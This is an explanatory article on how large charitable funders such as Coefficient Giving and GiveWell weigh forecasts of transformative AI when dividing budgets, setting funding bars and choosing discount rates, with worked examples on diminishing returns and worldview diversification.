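# How major philanthropic funders split budgets between short and long AI timelines

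## What do AI timelines have to do with a charitable budget?

Large charitable funders divide their money among causes such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this spending takes years or decades to produce its benefits. A child who takes deworming tablets this year may earn more as an adult, but mostly in the 2040s and after, and a new research institute may need ten years before its work has an effect. Funders who support such work assume that the world will stay similar enough for the benefits to arrive and be worth having. Some AI researchers and forecasters doubt this because they think AI may change the world as deeply as industrialisation did, within about a decade. A funder who takes them seriously has to decide how much money to allocate to that possibility.

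Much of the public discussion of this question comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to work out where a given sum does the most good. They compare causes using numerical estimates, so a change in their expectations about AI can change their grants.

### Transformative AI and when it might arrive

The usual name for AI on this scale is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, and the funder Open Philanthropy adopted that definition. Muehlhauser later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that people tend to misread it. Industrialisation multiplied incomes and moved most people in rich countries off the land, and a chatbot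 that speeds up office work falls far short of that, however many people use it. The definition covers both good and bad outcomes, from an end to poverty to human extinction.

AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A proper forecast is a probability distribution over possible years, though people often quote a single year. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, published by Forethought, shows why the distribution matters. It uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of early dates, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is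 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

Other forecasts from 2026 lie well to either side of Ord's. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In November METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

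In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepted METR's measurements but not the forecast. Tadepalli argued that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show what will happen afterwards, because AI may need data from other fields that faster research cannot supply. Tadepalli also doubted that AI had caused most of the speed-up, because Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments too, and staff who reported working many times faster were probably overstating it.

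The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey run in April and May, is at the late end of the range. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

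Part of the gap arises because people are forecasting different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between when a capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, since the survey's AGI is quite close to AI that automates all white-collar work, and the central dates are still some twenty years apart. The survey also closed before METR's report, so some of the experts may have changed their forecasts since. Funders therefore have no single agreed date to plan around.

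### From a forecast to the value of a grant

Analysts estimate a programme's cost-effectiveness by calculating how much good it does per dollar. For insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleeping children from malaria, they estimate what a net costs, how many children will sleep under it and how many deaths that will prevent. To compare nets with, say, clean water, they convert both results into a common unit. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, compares programmes with giving cash to very poor people. Its benchmark is the good done by enabling these people, who are assumed to live on $2.15 a day, to consume more (GiveWell, 2026). A programme at "10x" does ten times as much good as the same sum given in cash.

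Models usually count later benefits for less, reducing them by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At 4% a year, $100 of benefit counts as about $89 if it comes in 3 years and about $31 if it comes in 30. Reasons for discounting include the possibility that people will be richer in future, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, and the chance that the benefit never arrives. AI timelines affect both, but most directly the chance that the benefit never arrives, which GiveWell's model includes in its discount rate as "temporal uncertainty". According to the EA Forum topic page *Consequences of AI timelines*, timelines affect how much to discount work with delayed effects.

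Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance by 2038. In the extreme case where its arrival cancelled every benefit still to come, a benefit due in 3 years would keep about 90% of its expected value and one due in 2038 would keep half, before any ordinary discounting. The loss is smaller under the expert survey's forecast of an 80% chance of AGI this century, with even odds that it arrives by 2050 if it comes. That works out to roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so a benefit due that year would keep about 60%.

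A catastrophe could kill the people whom a programme helped, and an economic boom could make their extra earnings trivial, but villages in poor countries could also look much the same for years after an AI breakthrough. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord allowed for such delays, suggesting that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to learn to do senior jobs well, depending on the job. To judge how much value a slow benefit would lose, a funder therefore needs a view of both when the technology will arrive and what it would do to the people the grant is meant to help.

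### Short-timeline bets, long-timeline bets and fast-paying grants

A short-timeline bet is spending that is worth most if transformative AI arrives within about ten years. The standard example is AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage if they don't. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave $157 million to technical AI safety research in 2025 through more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This research may be among the last chances to prepare if transformative AI arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2070, other people will have had decades to do the work, using systems much closer to transformative AI.

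Childhood deworming is a bet on long AI timelines when the case for it rests on adult income. The tablets are cheap and the infection clears quickly, but in that case most of the estimated value comes from what the children earn decades later. That value depends on the world staying broadly continuous until then, with a labour market in which somewhat healthier or better-schooled workers still earn somewhat more.

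Most of the benefit from bednets comes soon after the grant. A net lasts for a few years and prevents deaths during those years, so its value depends little on AI timelines. Children who avoid malaria may also earn more later, and that benefit is as sensitive to AI as the income gains from deworming.

Global health programmes therefore differ in how quickly they produce benefits, and a funder who says that short timelines count against global health needs to say which part. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), malaria prevention and treatment received 39% of the money that GiveWell directed in its 2025 reporting year, which paid for about 16 million additional nets, among other things. Vaccination received another 12%. But the same budget included programmes to raise the incomes of very poor people, and research and scoping grants that may produce benefits only through later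 decisions. Medical research can be slower still. Coefficient helped pay for the late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine that one of its programme officers had co-invented years earlier as a graduate student.

AI safety is mixed in the same way. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and Coefficient counts it among its most important grantees. That growth took years, and a funder who was sure in 2019 that transformative AI was two years away would have had little reason to fund the programme.

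### Dividing, pacing and choosing

Timelines enter a budget through three decisions, which people who argue about them often run together.

One decision that AI timelines can affect is how to divide money between causes such as AI safety, global health and farm animals. A funder who comes to expect transformative AI soon may want to move money towards AI. But a larger AI budget does not by itself show that a funder has done so at the expense of another cause. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025, and when a budget grows that fast, one programme can expand without cuts to the others.

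Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. A foundation with an endowment can give it away over five years or over fifty, and the Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045. Funders who give every year make a similar choice when they set their funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which they will still make a grant. Lowering the bar gets more money out now but leaves less for better opportunities later. Funders adjust the bar as their income changes. GiveWell (2026) sets its bar so that it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, and as its projected funding rose this year, it lowered the bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6. Coefficient Giving, which also expects much more money, cut its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. The two funders' multiples aren't directly comparable, because GiveWell compares a grant with cash for someone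 in extreme poverty, while Coefficient compares it with cash for someone on a rich-country income, to whom a dollar matters far less.

The remaining decision is which grants to choose within a cause. Chris Conrad funds work on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for conventional meat. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) puts the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more, and asks how a funder who plans to stay in the field should respond. If AI speeds up research on growing meat from cells, regulatory approval may replace laboratory progress as the main obstacle, so grants for policy and regulatory work look better. Conrad wrote the piece quickly and is only about 70% confident in some version of it, but the example shows how a funder can act on short timelines without moving any money to AI safety.

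The same belief can thus lead to different budgets. A global health funder who becomes convinced that transformative AI is ten years away could move half the money to AI safety. It could also keep all the money in health but spend it in eight years instead of the planned thirty, or keep both the cause and the pace but buy more bednets and less deworming. An argument for one of these changes doesn't necessarily support the others.

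### Who the funders are

The organisations in this debate differ greatly in size and in whose money they handle. Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf. Its largest partner by far is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell relies on many more donors, and it deliberately holds money back because it aims to start each year with enough to cover that year's grants. In its 2025 reporting year, it raised $616 million and directed $427 million. The Gates Foundation is far bigger than either and is not part of effective altruism.

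Pooled funds, which collect gifts from many donors and let specialists choose the grants, are smaller. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*, only about three organisations in this network moved more than $100 million in 2024: Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and Founders Pledge, where entrepreneurs promise part of their proceeds to charity.

| Funder | Whose money | Yearly giving | Main causes |
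|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (until November 2025, Open Philanthropy) | Mostly Good Ventures; over $200 million from other donors in 2025 | Over $1 billion (2025) | Global health, AI safety, biosecurity, farm animal welfare, housing and economic growth |
| GiveWell | More than 35,000 donors, including Coefficient Giving | $427 million (February 2025 to January 2026) | Malaria, vaccination, malnutrition, water |
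| Gates Foundation | Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett | About $9 billion (2026 budget) | Global health, agriculture and development abroad; education in the United States |
| Pooled funds, such as Founders Pledge and Effective Altruism Funds | Entrepreneurs and other private donors | Over $100 million at Founders Pledge (2024); less at most others | Varies by fund: global health, climate, animal welfare, catastrophic risks |
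| Individual donors | Their own income or savings | $516 million to GiveWell and the charities it recommends, including gifts from family foundations (2025) | Each donor's own choice |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some money more than once. GiveWell's 2025 fundraising total includes $100 million from Coefficient Giving, and most of the rest is the $516 million from individual donors.

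## Why split a budget at all instead of funding the best option?

Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but charitable funders have less to fear from failure. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky pointed out that a grant that does no good carries no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy, so a funder can accept a high chance of failure for some chance of doing a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, therefore aimed to be risk-neutral. It tried to maximise expected good, meaning the good done in each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A risk-neutral funder who thinks AI safety research does more good per dollar than bednets seems to have no reason to fund bednets.

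The main reason to split a budget is diminishing returns. The most useful safety projects get money first, and later dollars go to weaker ones. Once a large funder has paid for enough safety research, the next dollar may do more good spent on bednets.

### Equal returns on the last dollar

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied this reasoning to human health and incomes. One example compares preventing malaria in sub-Saharan Africa with treating childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019, malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. Preventive malaria medicine costs roughly $5 to $6.50 per child per year. A funder trying to save the most children would start with the cheapest ways to prevent malaria, move on to more expensive ones,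 and fund cancer treatment only when the next dollar would save as many children there as it would if spent on malaria. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point.

In general, a budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each cause does the same amount of good. If the last dollar spent on malaria does more good than the last dollar spent on cancer, moving a dollar from cancer to malaria increases the total good. Each move lowers the return on malaria spending and raises the return on cancer spending. Once the returns are equal, moving more money doesn't help.

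Economists often describe diminishing returns with a single number, η (the Greek letter eta). If a programme already receives x dollars, the next dollar does an amount of good equal to a/x^η, where the weight a measures how good the programme is. When η is 1, doubling the spending halves the good that the next dollar does, and a higher η means that returns fall faster. Suppose another programme has weight b and receives y dollars. The last dollar does equal good in both when

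a / x^η = b / y^η

and rearranging this gives the ratio in which to divide the money:

x / y = (a / b)^(1/η)

Suppose a funder has $100 million to split between research on a new vaccine, which will help people in the late 2030s, and bednets, which help almost at once. Suppose also that research has a weight of 4 and nets a weight of 1, so at equal funding an extra dollar does four times as much good in research as in nets. At η = 1, the funder should spend $80 million on research and $20 million on nets, because the last dollar then does equal good in each (4/80 = 1/20 = 0.05).

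Now suppose there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before the vaccine and makes it worthless. Ord's forecast gives about that chance for 2038. The expected weight of the research falls from 4 to 2, while the nets stay at 1.

| η | Good done by the next dollar after spending doubles | Research/nets without early AI | Research/nets with a 50% chance of early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | 94/6 | 80/20 |
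| 1 | 50% of what it was | 80/20 | 67/33 |
| 2 | 25% of what it was | 67/33 | 59/41 |

A 50% chance that the research comes to nothing shifts only 8 to 14 percentage points of the budget. A funder with a large budget can therefore take short AI timelines quite seriously and still spend most of its money on work that pays off late. The shift is much larger relative to the smaller programme, nets, whose funding rises by two-thirds at η = 1 and more than triples at η = 0.5.

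In this example, the loss from keeping the old split would be fairly small. For all three values of η, the funder would do as much good as with $95–97 million divided correctly. The loss grows steeply as early AI becomes more likely. With a 90% chance of early AI, the research has an expected weight of only 0.4, and the best split at η = 1 gives it 29% of the budget. A funder who still spent 80% on research would do only as much good as with $54 million divided correctly.

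The example also leaves out any programme that becomes more valuable because AI may come soon. If AI safety research replaced the nets, the same forecast might double the research's weight from 1 to 2 and halve the vaccine's. The weights would then be equal, and the funder should divide the money evenly whatever η is.

### How fast do returns fall?

Nobody has measured η precisely, and the published figures are mostly modelling assumptions. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for GiveWell's programmes in 2021 and assumed logarithmic returns (η = 1) by default for its own grantmaking. The post also links η to the supply of good grants. Halving the funding bar doubles the total that can be spent if η is 1, and increases it more than sixfold if η is 0.375.

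GiveWell's returns may fall slowly because much of its money pays for direct delivery. A charity that hands out nets in one province can often do the same in the next, whereas a second research institute may struggle to find staff as good as the first one's. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the flatter curve partly to the type of project and partly to GiveWell's larger number of other donors. When two causes have different curves, the rule of equal returns still holds but the simple formula does not. The cause with the flatter curve absorbs most of any increase or cut in the budget.

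Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that, in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year would do only about twice as much good with ten times as much money. This implies an η of about 0.7, which would move the split in the vaccine example from 88/12 to 73/27.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect η to be near 1 in research and policy work. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, about as many costing $1–10 million to solve as $10–100 million, and the hard ones are worth no more on average than the easy ones. Each tenfold increase in spending then solves another batch of roughly equal value, which is the pattern η = 1 describes. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest, and warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

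That warning matters for AI safety, which was a tiny field when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015. Early grants can create the organisations that make later grants worthwhile, so returns may rise before they fall. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving says that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation themselves, and that the resulting projects far exceeded its funding bar. A funder who only compared the next dollar across existing charities would have missed these opportunities. With nearly every fund's budget growing in 2026, Coefficient Giving argues for focusing less on marginal trade-offs and more on starting such projects.

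### Donors too small to move the margin

In the formula, x and y are the total amounts each programme receives from all donors. A funder with $100 million can change those totals enough that the next dollar would do equal good in either programme. A $1,000 donation is too small to do that, so if the next dollar does more good in vaccine research than in nets, it will still do more good there after the donation. A donor who wants to do the most good should therefore give the whole $1,000 to research.

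Whether a donor is too small to split a gift depends on how far other funders' spending is from the ideal split. Suppose other funders have given $70 million to the research and $20 million to nets, with weights of 4 and 1 and η = 1. The research is $10 million short of its ideal share, so any donor with less than $10 million should fund only research. If that donor then comes to believe in the 50% chance of early AI, the next dollar does more good if spent on nets, and the whole gift should go there. A forecast that moves 13 percentage points of a large budget can therefore redirect all of a small donor's money.

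A risk-neutral donor who is unsure which programme is better still does the most expected good by funding the one with the highest expected value, because that value already accounts for the uncertainty. But splitting a small gift may do almost as much good if large funders have already brought the programmes' returns close together.

Karnofsky made the same distinction. He wrote that dividing money between worldviews did not make sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

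### When causes have no common unit

Funders can equalise returns only if they can measure them on one scale. For global health, Open Philanthropy built a scale whose unit is the value of giving a dollar to someone on a rich-country income. Favaloro and Berger (2021), in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, set that income at $50,000 a year. They assumed that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500. They then had to decide how to value a year of healthy life in these units.

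Estimates of that exchange rate varied widely. A study in rural Bangladesh implied that people valued a year of life at about 62% of a year's income, while a study in China implied about seven times a year's income. A survey that GiveWell commissioned among poor families in Kenya and Ghana found 2.1 to 3.8 times a year's income. Open Philanthropy raised its value for a year of healthy life from $50,000 to $100,000 and admitted that any exact figure seemed fairly arbitrary.

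Comparisons between people and animals are far less certain. GiveWell estimated in 2016 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies stop buying eggs from caged hens could spare more than 200 hens per dollar. Karnofsky supposed that each hen gained two years of life that were 25% better, which is equivalent to one year of hen life for each cent spent. If a year of hen life matters as much as a year of human life, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If humans matter 10 to 100 times as much, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good, but if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none.

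People who know the arguments disagree about which of two causes is better, yet almost any answer puts one far ahead of the other. Karnofsky used the word "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, moral values, or methods, such as how far to trust a speculative calculation. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds plausible, rather than only the one that seems most likely.

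Uncertainty about AI timelines doesn't by itself call for worldview diversification. A funder can multiply a grant's value by the chance that its benefits arrive, as in the vaccine example. Karnofsky made a similar distinction about animals in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018). He thought ordinary expected-value reasoning could handle the factual question of whether animals are conscious, but not disagreement about what humans owe them. Similarly, a funder can estimate how likely AI is to arrive by 2035 without a worldview, but needs one to decide how much future generations matter compared with children alive today.

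### Reasons beyond diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can justify backing several worldviews even if the funder can compare them. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others, and used his guess that ten times the money does twice the good. If an equal share spent on an ordinary worldview does one unit of good, splitting the budget equally does 14 units, while giving everything to the best worldview does 10. With η at 0.7, the allocation formula improves on the equal split by giving 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, which does 15.7 units. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. With his numbers, giving everything to the best worldview beats the equal split once it is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

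Karnofsky therefore needed other arguments, and his 2018 update explained the problem of units in more detail. Suppose a funder thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human, and otherwise that chickens don't matter. Measured in human lives, a chicken's expected value is at least 0.1% of a human's, which is enough to justify giving most of the money to chickens. But the funder could also measure everything in chicken lives. A human is then worth 100 chickens if chickens matter and an astronomical number if they don't, so even a small chance that they don't would justify giving all the money to humans. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the unit. Karnofsky found the calculation in human lives more intuitive, but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

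*Worldview Diversification*, an explainer Coefficient Giving published around the time it changed its name, treats this lack of a common scale as the most compelling reason to diversify. It concedes that the philosophical position is controversial, and accepts that diversifying means Coefficient will fail to maximise its impact by any single standard.

Another argument appeals to fairness. Suppose people with different values could make an agreement before they knew who would become rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would spend some of the money on the others' causes, because the rich person would give up relatively little and the others would gain a great deal. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share any winnings. Good Ventures planned to treat each share of its money as belonging to a different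 person with different values.

The 2018 update also appeals to an intuition about exceptional opportunities. Suppose that, given a funder's estimate of how much chickens matter, helping caged hens does 2,500 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, and a newly found treatment for a rare disease does 1,000 times as much. A funder that ranked all grants on a single scale would reject the treatment, because it does less than half as much good per dollar as helping hens. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, because doing so would achieve an extraordinary amount of good for people and sacrifice a fairly ordinary amount of good for hens.

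Splitting a budget also has practical advantages. A foundation that already has staff in several fields can expand one of them quickly when it changes its mind, and it can advise donors who have different values. It can also test its methods on causes with quick results, while a programme to prevent human extinction may never produce a visible success.

These practical reasons and the argument from diminishing returns both depend on having staff and a large budget. The argument about incomparable values applies to donors of any size, since someone with $1,000 who cannot compare helping hens with helping children has the same philosophical problem as a billionaire. Coefficient Giving still says that smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area, which fits its argument about diminishing returns better than its argument about incomparable values.

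### Neither hedging nor risk aversion

A funder can have reason to split its budget even if it is neither hedging nor risk-averse. A funder who hedges picks grants because they do well in the futures where its other grants do badly. A risk-averse funder accepts less expected good in return for a smaller chance of achieving nothing. The funder in the vaccine example has neither motive. It buys more nets because the expected value of the research has fallen, and it would buy the same number even if the nets and the research always succeeded or failed together.

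Some reasons to split a budget don't depend on diminishing returns. If the hundred-millionth dollar did as much good as the first, a risk-neutral funder would put everything into the programme with the highest expected value, but a risk-averse funder might still split. Worldview diversification would also still support splitting, but only through its arguments about fairness, incomparable values and practical benefits.

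One of those practical benefits does resemble risk aversion. Karnofsky noted that a funder that backs ten very different long shots can reasonably hope that one will succeed, which brings its actual results closer to its expected results. But he valued this as a way to learn. If a funder backs only one long shot and it fails, the funder cannot tell whether the cause was bad judgement or bad luck. Ten failures out of ten would be some evidence of bad judgement.

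### Who decides the shares?

Arguments for backing several worldviews don't determine how much money each should get. Karnofsky called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled", though he thought it solved many of the problems of using a single scale. He proposed adjusting the split for how plausible each worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what deals the worldviews might make if they were separate people.

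In one of Karnofsky's hypotheticals, a funder thinks worldview A is 80% likely and worldview B is 20% likely, but B's best opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A were right. Dividing the money by likelihood gives B 20%. If the funder instead treats the worldviews as comparable, their expected weights are 0.8 and 200, and the allocation formula at η = 1 gives B 99.6%. Karnofsky expected a compromise between the two methods, but his framework doesn't determine where between 20% and 99.6% it should fall.

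Equal shares also depend on how the funder draws up the list of worldviews. The 2018 update described three main ones: one focused on the long-term future, one on people in the nearer term, and one that also gives weight to animals in the nearer term. Coefficient's current list has four, including scientific and technological progress. Under equal shares, going from three worldviews to four would cut each share from a third to a quarter, even if nobody had learned anything new about animals or future generations. A funder can avoid this by dividing the budget according to plausibility and taking a new worldview's share from the one it splits off from. But the plausibility figures are also judgements. Karnofsky's figure of about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations, came from his sense that less than 1% would be too little and more than 50%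 too much.

The objection that the shares are arbitrary is therefore partly right. The framework gives reasons not to spend everything on one worldview, but it cannot show that 30% is better than 20%, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula. The framework's defenders can answer that using a single scale involves the same judgement, hidden in the choice of unit, as the example of chickens and humans shows.

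The imagined deals between worldviews allow news about AI to change each one's share. Karnofsky suggested that the long-term and near-term worldviews might agree in advance to give the long-term side more money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years rose above some level, and the near-term side more if it fell below another. He thought that if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, which favoured a larger share for the long-term worldview. He expected that worldview to receive at least half of all the money. But he gave no figure for either risk level, so the framework shows which way the shares would move but not how far.

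### What fixed shares can waste

Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, raised a different objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). Sempere showed that a funder who gives each cause a fixed sum every year can leave every worldview worse off than it needs to be.

In a hypothetical example, the last $1 million in this year's budget could save 100 lives or spare 3 million hens, while $1 million next year could save 300 lives or spare 1 million hens. If the funder moves $1 million from health to hens this year and from hens to health next year, it saves 200 more lives and spares 2 million more hens over the two years. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because both causes benefit, whatever a hen is worth compared with a human. It requires no common unit of value, so the claim that values are incomparable doesn't answer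 the objection.

Letting the worldviews trade does answer this objection, and Open Philanthropy's 2018 update already allowed for that. The update also set each worldview's share mostly as a share of total capital, not of each year's budget, so Open Philanthropy could save a worldview's money in a poor year and spend more in a good one. Sempere acknowledged that the scheme was probably more sophisticated than the simple version. But Open Philanthropy also planned to keep yearly budgets for each cause fairly stable and change them gradually over several years, which would bring back part of the waste. Gradual change does the most harm when opportunities may not last. If transformative AI could arrive in five years, a funder that takes three years to adjust has used up much of the time available.

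Sempere was not satisfied with trading either, because the exchange rate between lives and hens would depend on how well each side bargained rather than on what the funder values. Sempere preferred that funders estimate directly how much they value results in different causes, and judged that better estimates would cost a foundation of Open Philanthropy's size less than $10 million. But Sempere also called estimation very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, the area where the comparison matters most for AI. Better estimates would also leave the moral disagreement unresolved, because data can't settle how much a hen matters.

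A related objection is that if one programme's funding bar requires each grant to do twice as much good as another's, moving money to the stricter programme would do more good without increasing total spending. Favaloro and Berger accepted this reasoning within global health, and Coefficient Giving used it in 2026 to justify giving GiveWell enough money to bring their bars closer together. Their standard answer for other causes is that the bars have no common unit. The bar for preventing extinction can't be called twice as high as the bar for bednets if nobody can convert lives saved now into a lower risk of extinction.

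Coefficient doesn't apply that answer consistently. In its March 2026 letter, it describes equalising returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and says an extra dollar should do about the same amount of good in any of its funds. That requires at least a rough exchange rate between funds. Choosing a health grant over an animal grant of the same size also implies something about how much a funder values each result. The missing units explain why Coefficient can't calculate the loss from unequal bars, but there could still be a loss.

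Even estimates in a shared unit can have large errors. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports an exercise in which Coefficient's researchers and GiveWell's assessed the same grants. They agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's estimates for a sample of its own grants were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient's staff also disagree about how far to rely on a common scale. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, sees GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants as a modest extra form of worldview diversification. His co-author Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already capture those advantages.

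## Should global health cost-effectiveness models discount for transformative AI, and does GiveWell's?

In the vaccine example, a 50% chance of early AI halved the expected value of research whose benefits would have come in the late 2030s. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model accounts for such losses through temporal uncertainty, one part of the 4% annual discount rate GiveWell set in 2020. Critics have argued that this part is too small, given how soon many AI researchers expect transformative AI.

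The rate mainly affects which grants GiveWell chooses within global health, and it doesn't settle how quickly GiveWell should spend its money.

### How GiveWell arrived at 4%

In a short internal note, GiveWell (2020) built the discount rate from three parts. The researcher James Snowden chose 1.7% because people in poor countries will probably be richer in future, so the same percentage rise in income will matter somewhat less to them. Another 0.9% covers benefits that the model leaves out, such as less stress and better nutrition. These benefits probably compound, so earlier money does more good. The remaining 1.4% is for temporal uncertainty.

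Snowden reached 1.4% by judging the annual chance that an unforeseen event or longer-term change would stop the expected benefits. The note's examples are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability. It doesn't mention AI, but transformative AI would count as a major change in economic structure. Caitlin McGugan, who gave a second opinion, preferred a total discount rate of 6% but thought 4% was reasonable.

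GiveWell applied the rate to income but not to deaths. If a net prevented a child's death, the model counted the benefit in full, but it discounted the extra money that protected children might earn as adults.

Other organisations use higher discount rates than GiveWell's 4%. According to Joshi, of the charity-analysis group SoGive, the World Bank uses 10–12% and J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, uses 10%. But GiveWell discounts percentage gains in income, while the standard method discounts sums of money. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a 10% raise is worth more dollars the later it comes, so a 4% rate on percentage gains equals just over 7% on dollars. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, reported this as a significant criticism because it changes how GiveWell compares with other organisations.

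### Turning AI timelines into a yearly percentage

A forecast of AI timelines can be compared with the 1.4% once it is expressed as a hazard, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. If the chance of arrival within T years is p, and the hazard h is the same every year, then

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

An even chance of transformative AI within 10 years implies a hazard of 6.7% a year. Ord's even chance by 2038 implies 5.6%, and the roughly 40% chance by 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey implies 2.1%.

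GiveWell's whole allowance for temporal uncertainty is 1.4% a year. At that hazard, it would take about 49 years to reach an even chance of transformative AI. The expert survey implies a higher hazard, even though it gives one of the latest arrival dates among the 2026 forecasts. GiveWell's allowance also covers wars, pandemics and political collapse. If AI accounts for half of it, reaching an even chance would take about 99 years.

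### What happens to deworming and bednets

Deworming is the programme most exposed to this number. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay*, GiveWell models the income gains as starting eight years after treatment and staying constant for 40 years. For a child treated in 2026, they would run from 2034 to 2073. If each year's gain is worth one unit when it arrives, the total value today at a discount rate r is

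V = 1/(1 + r)^8 + 1/(1 + r)^9 + … + 1/(1 + r)^47

This comes to 15.0 units at GiveWell's 4% discount rate and 5.6 units at 9.3%, which replaces the 1.4% with a 6.7% hazard. The table compares deworming with a programme whose benefits are spread evenly over the first three years, and keeps the other two parts of GiveWell's rate at their combined 2.6%.

| Discount rate | Hazard included | Years until an even chance of a major change | Loss for deworming, compared with 4% | Loss for a three-year programme |
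|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4% | 49 | none | none |
| 5% | 2.4% | 29 | 19% | 2% |
| 6% | 3.4% | 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 7% | 4.4% | 15 | 45% | 5% |
| 9.3% | 6.7% | 10 | 63% | 9% |

The bottom row assumes that only AI could stop the benefits. If we kept GiveWell's 1.4% for everything else and added 6.7% for AI, the rate would be 10.7% and the loss for deworming would be 70%.

Losses this large can determine whether a grant goes ahead. A programme whose benefits arrive on the same timeline as deworming's would need to score about 11x at a 4% discount rate to stay above GiveWell's current 6x bar at 7%, and about 16x to stay above it at 9.3%.

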